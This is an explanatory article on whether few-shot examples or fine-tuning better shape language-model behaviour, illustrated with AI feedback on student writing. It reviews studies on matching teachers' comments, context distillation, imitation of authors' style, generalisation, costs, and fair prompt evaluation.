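1. A small model splits the feedback into separate points. "Well written, but make it shorter" becomes two.
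2. Another model rates how similar each of the teacher's points is to each of the model's, from 0 to 4. A 4 means they are almost equivalent, a 2 means they share an important point, and a 1 may mean only that both are praise.
3. An algorithm pairs the points one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.

Take these invented comments on the library letter, with their similarity ratings:

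| | Model: "What might the head teacher worry about?" | Model: "Say more about who stays late." |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher: "Who will supervise until five?" | 3 | 2 |
| Teacher: "What would it cost?" | 3 | 0 |

Pairing the first teacher comment with the first model comment would leave a pair worth nothing, for a total of 3. The other arrangement gives 2 + 3 = 5, so the algorithm chooses that one. The total then goes into three formulas:

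```
precision = total similarity / (4 × number of model points)
recall    = total similarity / (4 × number of teacher points)
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Precision falls when a model makes points the teacher didn't make, and recall falls when it misses points the teacher made. F1 is high only when both are high. Here precision and recall are both 5/8, so F1 is 0.625. If the model adds twelve comments that match nothing, recall stays at 0.625, but precision falls to 5/20 and F1 to 0.36.

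Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues tested 74 combinations of model and prompt. The highest F1 was 0.391, from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with five examples, on paragraphs where the teacher had made only one comment. Without the examples, the same model scored 0.387. On all 3,499 paragraphs with at least one comment, the best score was 0.317.

Many of the prompts limited the model to one comment, which lowers recall when the teacher made several, but this can't explain such low scores. The published precision and recall figures imply that the teachers made about 5,360 separate points. A model that made one perfect point per paragraph would have a recall of 0.65 and an F1 of 0.79.

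### How examples changed the score

Adding five examples to the prompt raised F1 by an average of 0.017. Naming the categories of feedback raised it by 0.035 when the prompt included the assignment's rubric and by 0.059 when it didn't. Limiting the model to one comment raised it the most, by an average of 0.090.

The averages hide a good deal. The next table shows GPT-5.1's results on all the paragraphs, always with the rubric in the prompt.

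| Categories named | Limit | Examples | Points per paragraph | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 0 | 1.9 | 0.253 |
| No | None | 5 | 1.6 | 0.305 |
| No | One comment | 0 | 1.1 | 0.296 |
| No | One comment | 5 | 1.1 | 0.302 |
| Yes | None | 0 | 5.1 | 0.136 |
| Yes | None | 5 | 1.2 | 0.285 |
| Yes | One comment | 0 | 1.1 | 0.316 |
| Yes | One comment | 5 | 1.1 | 0.307 |

The limit raised F1 from 0.136 to 0.316 when the prompt listed the categories, but by only 0.043 when it didn't. Listing the categories helped a little under the limit but lowered F1 a lot without it. With the list and no limit, GPT-5.1 made about five points per paragraph, perhaps because it treated every category as one it had to cover.

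Five examples more than doubled F1, to 0.285. The gain came mainly from reducing the number of points per paragraph from 5.1 to 1.2, since recall fell. The model seems to have learned from the examples how much feedback to give. A one-sentence instruction limiting the feedback worked slightly better, with an F1 of 0.316, and adding the examples to that instruction lowered the score to 0.307.

In the first two rows, GPT-5.1 made fewer points with examples, yet its recall rose from 0.285 to 0.310, so its points must have been closer to the teachers'. This suggests that examples can improve the choice of what to comment on, though it is only one comparison out of many. Examples could also have the opposite effect on smaller models. In one comparison without a limit, they increased Mistral-7B's output from 3.5 to 4.5 points per paragraph and lowered its F1 from 0.177 to 0.154.

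Naming the categories usually helped in this experiment, but definitions of much the same categories moved five of the six FEEDTYPE models away from the teachers. Both results can be right, because this experiment measured agreement on each paragraph and FEEDTYPE measured overall proportions. Praise may also contribute to the difference, since listing it may lead a model to start using it, and a general compliment gets a fairly high similarity rating against almost any other compliment.

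The five examples were teachers' comments chosen to cover the categories, so they had the same limitation as those in FEEDTYPE. They came from a collection spanning nine classes and were not matched to the teacher whose comments the model would have to reproduce. A prompt with five drafts and one teacher's comments on them, tested on new drafts from that teacher's class, might do better.

### What students and other judges preferred

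Examples look better when students choose between two sets of feedback. Sudo, who practises and teaches physical therapy, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro nine comments written earlier on other students' case reports. Thirty-five students in Japan then compared the model's feedback with and without these examples, not knowing which was which. Twenty-six found the feedback based on examples more useful. If students had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

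The interviews suggest why. Students said this feedback showed them what was missing and gave them sentences they could use. Like much human feedback, it also contained less praise. One student said the natural reaction to reading only this version was "Should I just rebuild the whole thing from scratch?" Another thought a teacher had written it while pretending to be an AI.

An 18-item questionnaire gave weaker results. Students' answers favoured the feedback based on examples on several items about fairness and usefulness, and the other version on two items about feelings, but none of the differences remained significant after Sudo corrected for the number of comparisons. The study had fewer than half the 74 students it needed to detect a moderate effect reliably. It also measured only what students thought of the feedback, not whether their reports improved.

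A single example can greatly change tone and content, and not always as intended. Ippisch, Herklotz and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, had GPT-4o give feedback on 179 answers from a practice statistics exam. They tested detailed instructions alone, then with one example of good feedback added. They also tried the longer prompt on a fine-tuned version of the model. The table shows the percentage of replies that contained each kind of feedback.

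| Kind of feedback | Instructions only | With one example | Fine-tuned, with the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the underlying concept | 23.7 | 25.3 | 19.5 |
| Strategies for learning | 89.9 | 95.6 | 96.0 |
| Ways for students to check their own learning | 77.8 | 33.1 | 43.2 |
| Personal praise | 12.7 | 72.9 | 12.1 |

The instructions called for every kind of feedback in the table except praise. The example included all the requested kinds, but its advice on checking one's own learning was hard to spot, and its last sentence could be read as praise. GPT-4o apparently followed the most visible features of the example, even where they conflicted with the instructions. Ippisch and colleagues suggest that a different example might have produced different results.

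Fine-tuning removed most of the praise but restored little of the missing advice. It cost €14.56, compared with €0.63 for the prompt with one example. However, the researchers had trained the model to classify pieces of feedback, not to write them, so the experiment provides little evidence about training on good comments. They also counted only whether each kind of feedback was present, so useless advice scored as well as good advice.

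*Exploring LLM Prompting Strategies for Joint Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation* (Stahl, Biermann and colleagues, 2024) tested Mistral-7B on school essays with no examples, one example, and two to eight examples in the prompt. The model scored each essay and then wrote feedback for the student. The feedback averaged 8.04, 8.39 and 8.42 out of 10 for helpfulness, respectively.

The gain is small, and the ratings came from Mistral-7B itself. Its ratings correlated with human ones (0.61), but the human judges compared different instructions, not different numbers of examples. Each example contained an essay, its score and a justification written for examiners rather than students, with phrases such as "inadequate support and detail". Asking only for feedback, without a score, raised the average rating to 8.96 with no examples, a larger improvement than the examples had produced.

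### When there is a right answer

Examples helped much more when the model had to check an essay for specific ideas. In *Criteria for Demonstration Examples for LLM Assessment of Science Essays*, Sheikhi Karizaki, Li and Passonneau used essays by middle-school students who had studied energy with simulated roller coasters. GPT-4o had to decide whether each essay expressed each of six main ideas, such as that a heavier cart has more energy.

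Without examples, the model's F1 was 64.6%, using the ordinary version of F1, which counts each answer as right or wrong. With one essay that expressed the idea and one that didn't, F1 rose to 79.9%, and adding a second essay that expressed the idea raised it to 83.8%. A single example of either kind gave poor results. On a separate set of essays, the best prompt scored 83.3%, compared with 70.0% and 71.1% for two programs built for this purpose.

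Sheikhi Karizaki and colleagues then tried 60 combinations of three examples. The best scored 84.7%, only about a point more than their first choice. For the negative example, an ordinary student essay worked about as well as a polished essay with the relevant sentence removed. Prompts with one particular essay as a positive example tended to do best, perhaps because that essay set out the ideas almost as a list.

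The examples probably helped because they showed how explicitly a student had to state an idea for it to count. That is a fairly narrow standard, and an essay that meets it and one that falls short show where the cutoff is. Choosing one comment from everything a teacher might say involves many such standards, and also deciding which of them matter most.

A developer could use this by splitting the feedback task into two steps. For the library letter, the model would first answer a few closed questions, such as whether the draft considers what its reader already knows. The prompt would include positive and negative examples for each question. The model would then write its comment based on its answers. The first step would be easy to test against a teacher's judgement, but somebody would still have to decide which problem matters most when the model finds several.

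### Whether matching one teacher is the right goal

A model could disagree with the teacher and still give useful feedback. If a paragraph has a false claim and a weak ending, and the teacher mentions only the ending, a comment about the claim would lower the model's F1 even if it helped the student more.

Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues answer that good feedback has no single definition, so the most defensible standard is the judgement of the teacher who set the assignment. They asked a writing expert to rank 60 pieces of model feedback, and the rankings correlated strongly with F1 (0.84). But the expert ranked them against the teacher's comments, so the correlation shows that F1 measures resemblance to those comments, not usefulness. The researchers had also picked texts with very different scores, which makes a high correlation more likely.

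A high score doesn't necessarily mean the feedback is good. Suppose a model ignored the composition students' final drafts and wrote "Nice work" on every paragraph. In those drafts, 85% of the teacher's comments were praise. If each match with praise earned a similarity of 3 out of 4 and everything else earned 0, F1 would be 0.85 × 3/4, or about 0.64, which is far above any of the 74 results.

The main gap in the comparison is that the SEFORA study did not measure how well one teacher's comments match another's on the same paragraphs. GPT-5.1's score of 0.316 would be respectable if two good teachers typically scored 0.4 against each other, but poor if they scored 0.7. Wang and colleagues provide a partial answer for marks, which are easier to compare than comments. They found that human assessors' marks almost always agreed more closely with one another than with the models' marks. Teachers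 therefore seem to share some standards that models don't, so a low match with one teacher probably reflects more than that teacher's personal taste.

This objection applies less to the evidence of narrow habits. A model could have a broad conception of feedback and still get a low F1 if its comments varied with the draft but differed from the teacher's. Requests for elaboration in most paragraphs are harder to defend, particularly when a paragraph already has plenty of detail.

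The most direct measure of usefulness is what students do with the comments. In *Optimizing Language-Focused Writing Feedback from Large Language Models through Prompt Engineering* (2026), Tian, Potter and colleagues had 113 undergraduates write a story and revise it with feedback from one of four prompts, none of which included examples. According to their initial analyses, a plain request produced mostly comments on accuracy. Adding a rubric, measurements of the student's language, or both produced more comments on how to develop the writing. The researchers expect these comments to lead to better revisions, but have not yet reported whether they did.

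## When training does what examples cannot

In the feedback studies, examples often changed how much a model wrote and how it sounded, but seldom brought its choice of subject much closer to a teacher's. Examples have changed base models far more. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic used a prompt to make a base model act as an assistant, then trained the model to act that way without the prompt. Later studies compared prompting with training and found that each does some things better than the other.

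### An assistant made from 14 conversations

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) placed a prompt before requests to base models with up to 52 billion parameters. The prompt contained 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words, in which an AI assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers had written it without much planning, before they designed any tests.

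None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation, yet the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour and got better at picking the less harmful of two replies in about 50 test cases. Someone teaching a model with feedback examples would want them to generalise like this, to situations they do not cover. The explanation is probably the one Berczi and colleagues gave for their Hitler facts. A polite, careful helper is a familiar character in training text, and a model that has identified the character can predict how it would respond to a dangerous request.

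The prompt worked better with large models than with small ones. On coding problems, it lowered the smaller models' scores but raised the scores of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models.

Much of the prompt may have been unnecessary. Paid raters preferred replies written with all 14 conversations in the prompt to replies written with just one, but only 56% of the time for the 13-billion-parameter model and 53% for the largest. The same raters preferred the largest model to the 13-billion-parameter one only 55% of the time, so they may have missed real differences.

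These examples needed to change less than feedback examples do, because the prompt only had to make a base model more likely to answer a question than to add more questions. It did not have to overcome a habit that training had deliberately given the model.

### Turning a prompt into weights

A 4,600-word prompt fills part of the context window and adds computation to every request. Fine-tuning the model on the 14 conversations would avoid both problems, but it changes the model's predictions about text in general, whereas a prompt changes its predictions about what comes next. Askell and colleagues illustrated the difference with counting. If a prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 63, the model predicts 64 next. If researchers fine-tune the model on that list instead, it becomes very good at continuing a count but doesn't predict that a new text will open with 64.

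Askell and colleagues therefore trained the model to behave without the prompt as it had behaved with it. They called this context distillation, and it has four steps:

1. Collect ordinary text. They used half general training text and half questions and answers from Stack Exchange, a group of advice websites.
2. Put the prompt before each piece of text, run the original model, and record the probabilities of its 50 likeliest tokens at every position.
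3. Remove the prompt and run the model that is to be trained on the same text.
4. Adjust the weights so that its probabilities move towards the recorded ones, treating all the tokens outside the top 50 as one extra category.

If C is the prompt and X is the text, training reduces this quantity, where D is the measure of difference from the formula for comparing teachers' and models' comments:

```
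loss = D( P_original(X | C), P_trained(X) )
```

Suppose that, with a good feedback prompt, a model begins its comment on the library letter with "Who" 60% of the time, "Try" 30% and something else 10%. Without the prompt, the figures are 20%, 70% and 10% (all invented). The loss at this position is:

```
0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.2) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.7) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.1) = 0.584
```

The loss falls towards zero as training brings the two sets of figures closer together. A school could train a model this way on drafts that no teacher has marked, because the prompted model could write the comments.

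The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many of the tests, but not all. Raters slightly preferred the prompted versions, choosing them about 53% of the time.

### Three examples and a remaining gap

By 2023, companies were training assistants on large collections of sample answers and human ratings. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined how much this training changes a model. For each token in answers from the chat version of Llama-2-7B, they checked what the base model would have chosen after the same words. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The biggest differences were in words such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember". They concluded that the training mainly teaches a style and that the knowledge comes from the base model.

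This comparison may understate what training does, because the base model always continued from the chat model's words. Once a comment on a student's letter has begun "Who might", the rest is fairly predictable. Only a token or two may determine whether the comment asks about the reader or corrects a sentence, and Lin and colleagues found that the two models differed most near the start of an answer.

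They then tried to get the same style from a 1,011-token prompt containing general instructions and three example questions with answers. One question was about renewable energy, one asked the model to play a detective, and one asked how to torture a friend who had stolen money. The example answers had friendly openings and organised detail, and the one about torture explained what was wrong with the idea and suggested something better. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the models' answers to 1,000 new requests on a scale of 1 to 5.

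| Base model | With the three examples | Trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Llama-2-7B scored only 3.18 with plainly worded examples and no general instructions, so the wording of the example answers probably mattered a great deal.

The result held up less well on newer models. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) ran the same prompt on MT-Bench. Each question in this test has a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores the answers out of 10. For seven of the nine models, the trained version scored higher on first answers than the prompted one. The two exceptions, shown in the top two rows below, were models that Lin and colleagues had used.

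| Base model | First answer, examples | First answer, trained | Follow-up, examples | Follow-up, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Some of the prompt's apparent success came from Lin and colleagues' decoding settings, which made the models always pick the most likely token and penalised repetition. With those settings, a later version of Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on first answers without any examples and 7.00 with them. Adding more good examples helped, but the benefit levelled off after 10 to 30, even though Llama-3.1-8B had room for more than 200.

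Zhao and colleagues also tested whether wrong answers do harm when the output is free text, which Min and colleagues had not done. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.25 with no examples and 7.81 with six examples whose answers matched their questions. When the researchers moved each answer to the next question, the score fell to 2.13. Mismatched free text evidently does much more damage than random labels usually do. If someone shuffled a teacher's comments among the drafts in a prompt, the model would probably write worse feedback than with no examples.

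The same six answers without any questions raised the score to 6.98, slightly less than half of the full gain. This part of the gain can only have come from the answers themselves, including their style. The rest required the model to see which answer belonged to which question. In feedback, that pairing shows how a teacher chooses what to comment on.

### Imitating fifty authors

Prose style is a harder test for examples, because chat models already have a recognisable style of their own, with clichés, ornate description and needless explanation. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), 28 writers, nearly all from American graduate programmes in creative writing, competed with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The task was to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang or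 Salman Rushdie. Writers and models received the same prompt, which contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and a summary of the passage to be written.

For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the author's complete works. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe the content of each passage, and trained the model to produce the original passage from the description. They left the passage the model would later have to imitate out of the training data.

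The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then compared pairs of texts, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. No writer judged a pair containing their own work. When judging style, readers also saw the author's original passage.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 75% chance is odds of 3. Every pair has one winner, so if readers choose the AI text with probability p, they choose the human text with probability 1 − p. The ratio of the two odds is:

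```
odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = (p / (1 − p))²
```

A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 means that readers preferred the human text. Because of the square, the ratios make preferences look stronger than they were. A ratio of 8.16 means that readers chose the AI text 74% of the time, not 89% as it would without the square. The percentages in brackets in the table show how often readers chose the AI text. Those for the prompted models come from this formula.

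| Readers | Judging | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Trained writers | Style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| General readers | Quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| General readers | Style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

The trained writers strongly preferred human work to prompted AI work, but after fine-tuning they preferred the AI work. For quality, this reversal was modest, with a confidence interval for the ratio of 1.16 to 3.02. The general readers already preferred the prompted models' writing for quality, so the need for training depended on who was judging. The general readers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance, while the trained writers agreed moderately.

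In a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) give figures that look more one-sided. The trained writers preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases when the model was prompted, and the AI text in 62% of cases when it was fine-tuned. Each case was decided by a majority of three judges, which magnifies a moderate preference. If each judge independently chose the human text 73% of the time, at least two of the three would choose it about 82% of the time.

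The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted texts as machine-written, 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and none of the human ones. Trained writers were less likely to choose a prompted text the more strongly Pangram rated it as AI, but this link was much weaker for fine-tuned texts. Cliché density accounted for about 16% of the link in the prompted texts and almost none of it in the fine-tuned ones.

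### Whether prompting can remove the house style

The study shows that one prompt failed to remove the house style of three models from 2024. That isn't enough evidence to conclude that only training can remove a model's house style. Newer models may do better with the same prompt.

Fine-tuning also used 583 times as many tokens as prompting on average, according to Chakrabarty and Dhillon. The extra text doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, because results were about as good for authors with few books, such as Tony Tulathimutte with two, as for those with many, such as Haruki Murakami with 22. But even two books contain far more text than 20 excerpts. A fairer test would put both of Tulathimutte's books in the prompt, which would now fit easily in a million-token context window, or fine-tune the model on only the 20 excerpts.

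GPT-4o was the only one of the three models that outsiders could fine-tune through its developer's service, so the study can't show whether the others would have improved as much. When a fine-tuned text left out part of the required content, the researchers generated it again. They also had GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrasing and inconsistencies in the fine-tuned texts before anyone judged them, but describe no such correction for the prompted texts. This extra work may have raised the quality scores, though it is unlikely to explain the large gain in style. For 29 of the 30 authors, fine-tuning made readers more likely to choose the AI text for style, and for 24 it made them more likely to choose it for quality.

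Adding more excerpts to the prompt might not have helped. In *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (August 2026), Zhang, Ni and colleagues tried up to 20 excerpts per author in a prompt and found that imitation was best with five. They used two models with eight billion parameters and short texts (paper titles, headlines and tweets), so the best number could differ for a stronger model writing fiction. Fine-tuning beat the five-excerpt prompt on average with both models, though it again used more text, up to 50 pieces per author.

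Their work also suggests why training is good at removing a habit. When a model trains on an author's sentence, every token produces a correction:

```
correction for a token = (1 if the author used it, otherwise 0)
                         − the model's probability for it
```

Suppose the author wrote "The garden was a mess", but after "The garden was a" the model gives "tapestry" a probability of 0.5 and "mess" only 0.1. The training correction is +0.9 for "mess" and −0.5 for "tapestry", so training pushes down the cliché the model rated most likely, even though the author never used it. A prompt shows only what the author wrote. The model has to infer from the absence of "tapestry" that it should avoid the word, and that absence is weak evidence because five excerpts also lack many other words.

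Zhang and colleagues computed these corrections without training, estimated how each would affect the model's next word on a new task, and adjusted the word probabilities as the model wrote. With Qwen3-8B, this method's output had an average word overlap of 0.335 with the author's real text, compared with 0.321 for fine-tuning and 0.271 for prompting. Much of fine-tuning's effect may therefore come from comparing the model's predictions with the author's choices, which in principle can be done without changing the weights.

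A prompt can include such a comparison. In *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing* (2025), the essayist Gwern Branwen describes "anti-examples". He asks a model to edit good human writing, which turns it into typical chatbot prose, and then uses the model's version as the input and the original as the desired output. He reports, without giving measurements, that this seems especially useful for fiction, and that suggestions improve further if the model must first consider why its earlier ones were bad.

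To use this for feedback, a developer could ask the model to improve a teacher's comment on the letter about the late bus and then reverse the result. The model's version here is invented:

```
<example>
  <input>Great use of personal experience! To strengthen your request,
  consider providing evidence of demand for a later service.</input>
  <output>Your poor boots. The bus company will want to know whether
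  anyone else would get on at five. Who could you ask?</output>
</example>
```

Both comments make the same point, so the pair mainly shows how to phrase it. It can correct tone precisely but helps little with choosing what to comment on. Contrasting pairs like those Gao and Das used are better for that, because the two comments can be about different things.

### How prompting and fine-tuning generalise

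None of these comparisons of style kept the amount of text equal. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) controlled this more carefully in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash a set of invented facts, either in the prompt or as training data, and asked questions that required using the facts in a new way.

One set of facts described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". For some of them the name always came before the description, while others appeared in both orders. In the test, the model had to name celebrities in the first group from their descriptions. It was nearly always right when the facts were in the prompt, but nearly always wrong after fine-tuning on them, because it favoured other names that had followed descriptions in the training data.

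Other sets used made-up words. Given "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", for example, the model had to conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than guessing on these sets, but prompting did much better than fine-tuning. Prompting's advantage was smaller when the facts belonged to a large, connected system of 110 categories, and it almost disappeared when the model had only one fact about a category. For the largest sets, the prompt held only an eighth of the documents because the model did worse with very long prompts.

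Fine-tuning improved greatly when the researchers expanded the training data. They put the original facts in a prompt, had a model write rephrasings, reversals and conclusions, and added these to the training set. The added sentences contained no new information, yet fine-tuning on the larger set often beat prompting. As in context distillation, the model trains on output it produced with the help of a prompt.

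A school's feedback policy could cause the same problem. A model trained on the sentence "Give first drafts one question and no corrections" might complete that sentence perfectly and still correct a first draft. The training set would also need drafts with comments that follow the policy, including drafts where following it means ignoring an obvious mistake. A model given the policy in its prompt is more likely to work out how to apply it.

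Zhao and colleagues, however, found a case where fine-tuning generalised better. They used the same sample questions and answers, from three to several thousand, either as examples in the prompt or as training data. On first answers, the two methods did equally well with Mistral-7B up to about 50 examples, and training did better beyond that. With Llama-3.1-8B, prompting did better from three to 30 examples, and training needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match prompting's best score.

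Adding examples to the prompt lowered both models' scores on follow-up questions, eventually to below the base model's score with no examples. Adding the same examples to the training set raised their scores. Each example was a single question with a single answer, and Zhao and colleagues think the prompted models copied this pattern instead of adapting to a longer conversation. When the prompt examples included follow-ups, Llama-3.1-8B's score on follow-up questions rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

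These results are compatible because the two studies tested different things. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a model could draw conclusions from statements, which is easier when the statements are in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model would keep answering in the way its examples showed when the situation was unlike those examples. A teacher who wants a model to discuss revisions with a student over several messages should therefore include at least one example of such a discussion.

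### Costs, revisions and side effects

Fine-tuning costs money once, while examples cost a little on every request. If the provider charges the same per token for both models, fine-tuning starts to pay for itself after this many requests:

```
break-even = training cost / (example tokens per request × price per token)
```

Chakrabarty and colleagues assumed a price of $25 per million training tokens, which put the total cost for one author at $25 to $276. Training on a teacher's comments would take less text. Three training passes over 500 drafts with comments, at 300 tokens each, would use 450,000 tokens and cost $11.25. Putting five examples of the same length in the prompt would add 1,500 tokens to each request, or $0.003 at a made-up price of $2 per million. Training would then become cheaper after 3,750 requests, about as many as three or four classes of 30 would make in a year if every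 student submitted a draft each week.

Caching makes the break-even point much higher. Lin and colleagues note that a system can process an unchanging prompt once and reuse the result. If this cut the price of the example tokens by 90%, fine-tuning would pay for itself only after 37,500 requests. For most schools, neither sum matters as much as the time a teacher would need to write or check 500 comments.

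Prompts are also much easier to revise. If the examples make a model ask too many questions, a developer can replace one and rerun the practice drafts within minutes. Changing a fine-tuned model requires preparing new data and training again. Zhang and colleagues point out that giving hundreds of people their own models requires a training job and stored weights for each person, plus retraining whenever someone produces new material. A prompt can move to a newer model with some retesting, but fine-tuning has to be redone, and the new model's developer may not allow it.

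Training has the advantage that its effect is always present. A model that relies on examples can quickly go wrong when the conversation departs from them, as Zhao and colleagues' follow-up questions show. But a trained habit also persists when it is unwanted. A model fine-tuned to respond to students with one gentle question might do the same with a teacher who asks it to list every error in a draft.

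Training can also damage abilities unrelated to the task. Lin and colleagues cite a 2023 case in which fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on one set of instructions lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 42.5 to 30.3, and fine-tuning on another set lowered its score on a reasoning test from 36.9 to 2.8. In their own tests, Mistral-7B with three examples in the prompt correctly answered that Facebook's parent company had changed its name, but the trained version answered that it had not. These models are old and the damage depends on the training data, so the figures don't predict how much damage other training will do, but they are a reason to test general abilities afterwards.

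Fine-tuned models can also memorise their training text. Chakrabarty and colleagues checked for this and regenerated the text on the rare occasions when a model reproduced an author's wording. A school that trained a model on real student drafts would need a similar check, or one student's sentences might appear in another student's feedback.

It is sensible to develop the behaviour with a prompt first, while mistakes are easy to fix, and to train only when the prompt works on varied drafts and there are enough requests to justify training. Context distillation can train the model without new comments from the teacher, but it copies whatever the prompted model does. If the prompted model still produces a request for a clearer thesis statement for every student, the trained model will too, and deleting an example from the prompt will no longer fix it.

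## Testing whether the behaviour has changed

If a developer rewrites a prompt until the comments on 20 practice drafts look right, the result may suit only those 20 drafts, because with enough attempts some version will do well on them by luck. A fair test uses new drafts and compares the prompt with others, including one without the examples, since the instructions alone might have produced the same comments.

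### Choosing a prompt without using up the test drafts

Brown and colleagues tried different wordings and numbers of examples for GPT-3 and kept what worked best on a labelled set with many more examples than each prompt held. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021), Perez, Kiela and Cho measured how well models do when the prompt is chosen without those additional labelled examples.

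They used nine models, with 82 million to 175 billion parameters, and 41 kinds of fact, such as where someone was born. For each kind they had about 12 wordings of the question and had to choose one using only five answered examples. They tried two methods:

1. Cross-validation: hide one answer, put the other four examples in the prompt, and record the probability the model gives to the hidden answer. Repeat for all five.
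2. Minimum description length: add the examples one at a time, and record the probability of each answer given only the examples before it.

```
cross-validation:    average of −log P(answer i | input i, the other four examples)
description length:  average of −log P(answer i | input i, the examples before i)
```

Either way, the wording with the lowest average wins. The researchers averaged over all 120 orders of the five examples.

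Both methods did only slightly better than picking a wording at random. The wordings they chose scored 5 to 7 points below the one that did best on held-out questions. With the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. The chosen wording also had about a 27% chance of scoring around 13 points below average. Using 40 examples instead of five brought no clear improvement, though the researchers tried this only on models with up to 6.7 billion parameters.

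Perez and colleagues concluded that earlier work had greatly overestimated what models can do with a few examples. They identified the best wording using the same test questions they scored it on, so some of its lead is luck. Alignment Newsletter's *Newsletter #152* gives a slightly lower estimate of 3 to 5 points. Either figure matters when two prompts differ by about that much.

Some studies now keep test examples separate from those used to improve the prompt. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller models. They used one set of examples to find errors, a second to measure accuracy and help choose between prompts, and a third to test only the first and final prompts. Over 17 runs, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the second set but only 5.2 on the third. When they deliberately let GPT-5 see the test examples, accuracy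 was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when they didn't.

Small practice sets still mislead people. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 practice examples right but differed by more than eight points on 120 new ones. In *MAGE* (2026), prompts that a program had tuned on 30 examples scored 34.0%, while the original prompt scored 62.4%. *TextReg* (2026) warns that a tuned prompt can do well on new examples from the same source but fail on a related task, so testing on such examples may not be enough. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) therefore tested on 254 topics that were not used in tuning.

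For feedback on writing, a developer with about 150 drafts could proceed like this:

1. Set aside 100 drafts, from assignments that appear nowhere else in the process, and don't read the model's comments on them yet.
2. Decide what will count as success, such as more comments on a draft's ideas where the ideas need work.
3. Use the other drafts to write examples and compare prompts, then settle on one.
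4. Run that prompt and the comparison prompts on the 100 test drafts.
5. Remove anything that reveals which prompt produced a comment, shuffle the comments, and have people sort and rate them.
6. Report every prompt tried, the number of drafts used to choose between them, and the result on the test drafts.

If the result is disappointing and the developer revises the prompt, those 100 drafts become practice drafts and the next test needs new ones.

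### Prompts that test other explanations

Suppose the comments are better with five examples than with the developer's old prompt. Each comparison below tests a different explanation for the improvement. The last three keep the instructions the same.

| Comparison prompt | Explanation it tests | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A plain request with no examples | The model would have done this anyway | Comments are just as good |
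| The full instructions with no examples | The instructions did the work | Comments are just as good |
| The same examples in another order | The last example has too much influence | The kind of comment changes with the last example |
| The same drafts with the comments swapped around | The model learned only the teacher's manner | Comments are just as well chosen |
| Unrelated text of equal length | Any long prompt would have had this effect | Comments improve by as much |

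Comparing examples with instructions is fair only if the developer has put as much work into the instructions as into the examples. Otherwise, the comparison would favour the examples. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar case about comparing models, whose rankings changed when each had a prompt tuned for it.

Swapped comments can themselves make the output worse, as Zhao and colleagues' mismatched answers did, so a large drop would exaggerate how much the correct pairing helps. It is also useful to test a prompt that shows the teacher's comments without any drafts. If the model chooses better comments with the full examples than with this prompt, it is probably using the link between draft and comment.

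The unrelated text also needs some care. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, Ovcharov (2026) replaced examples with random text of the same length and measured how far the internal states of 12 models moved. Random text produced between 11% and 79% of the movement that real examples did, depending on the model. A change inside the model is therefore weak evidence that it has used the content of the examples. But random text differs from examples in more than length, as Ovcharov acknowledges, and he did not report its effect on accuracy.

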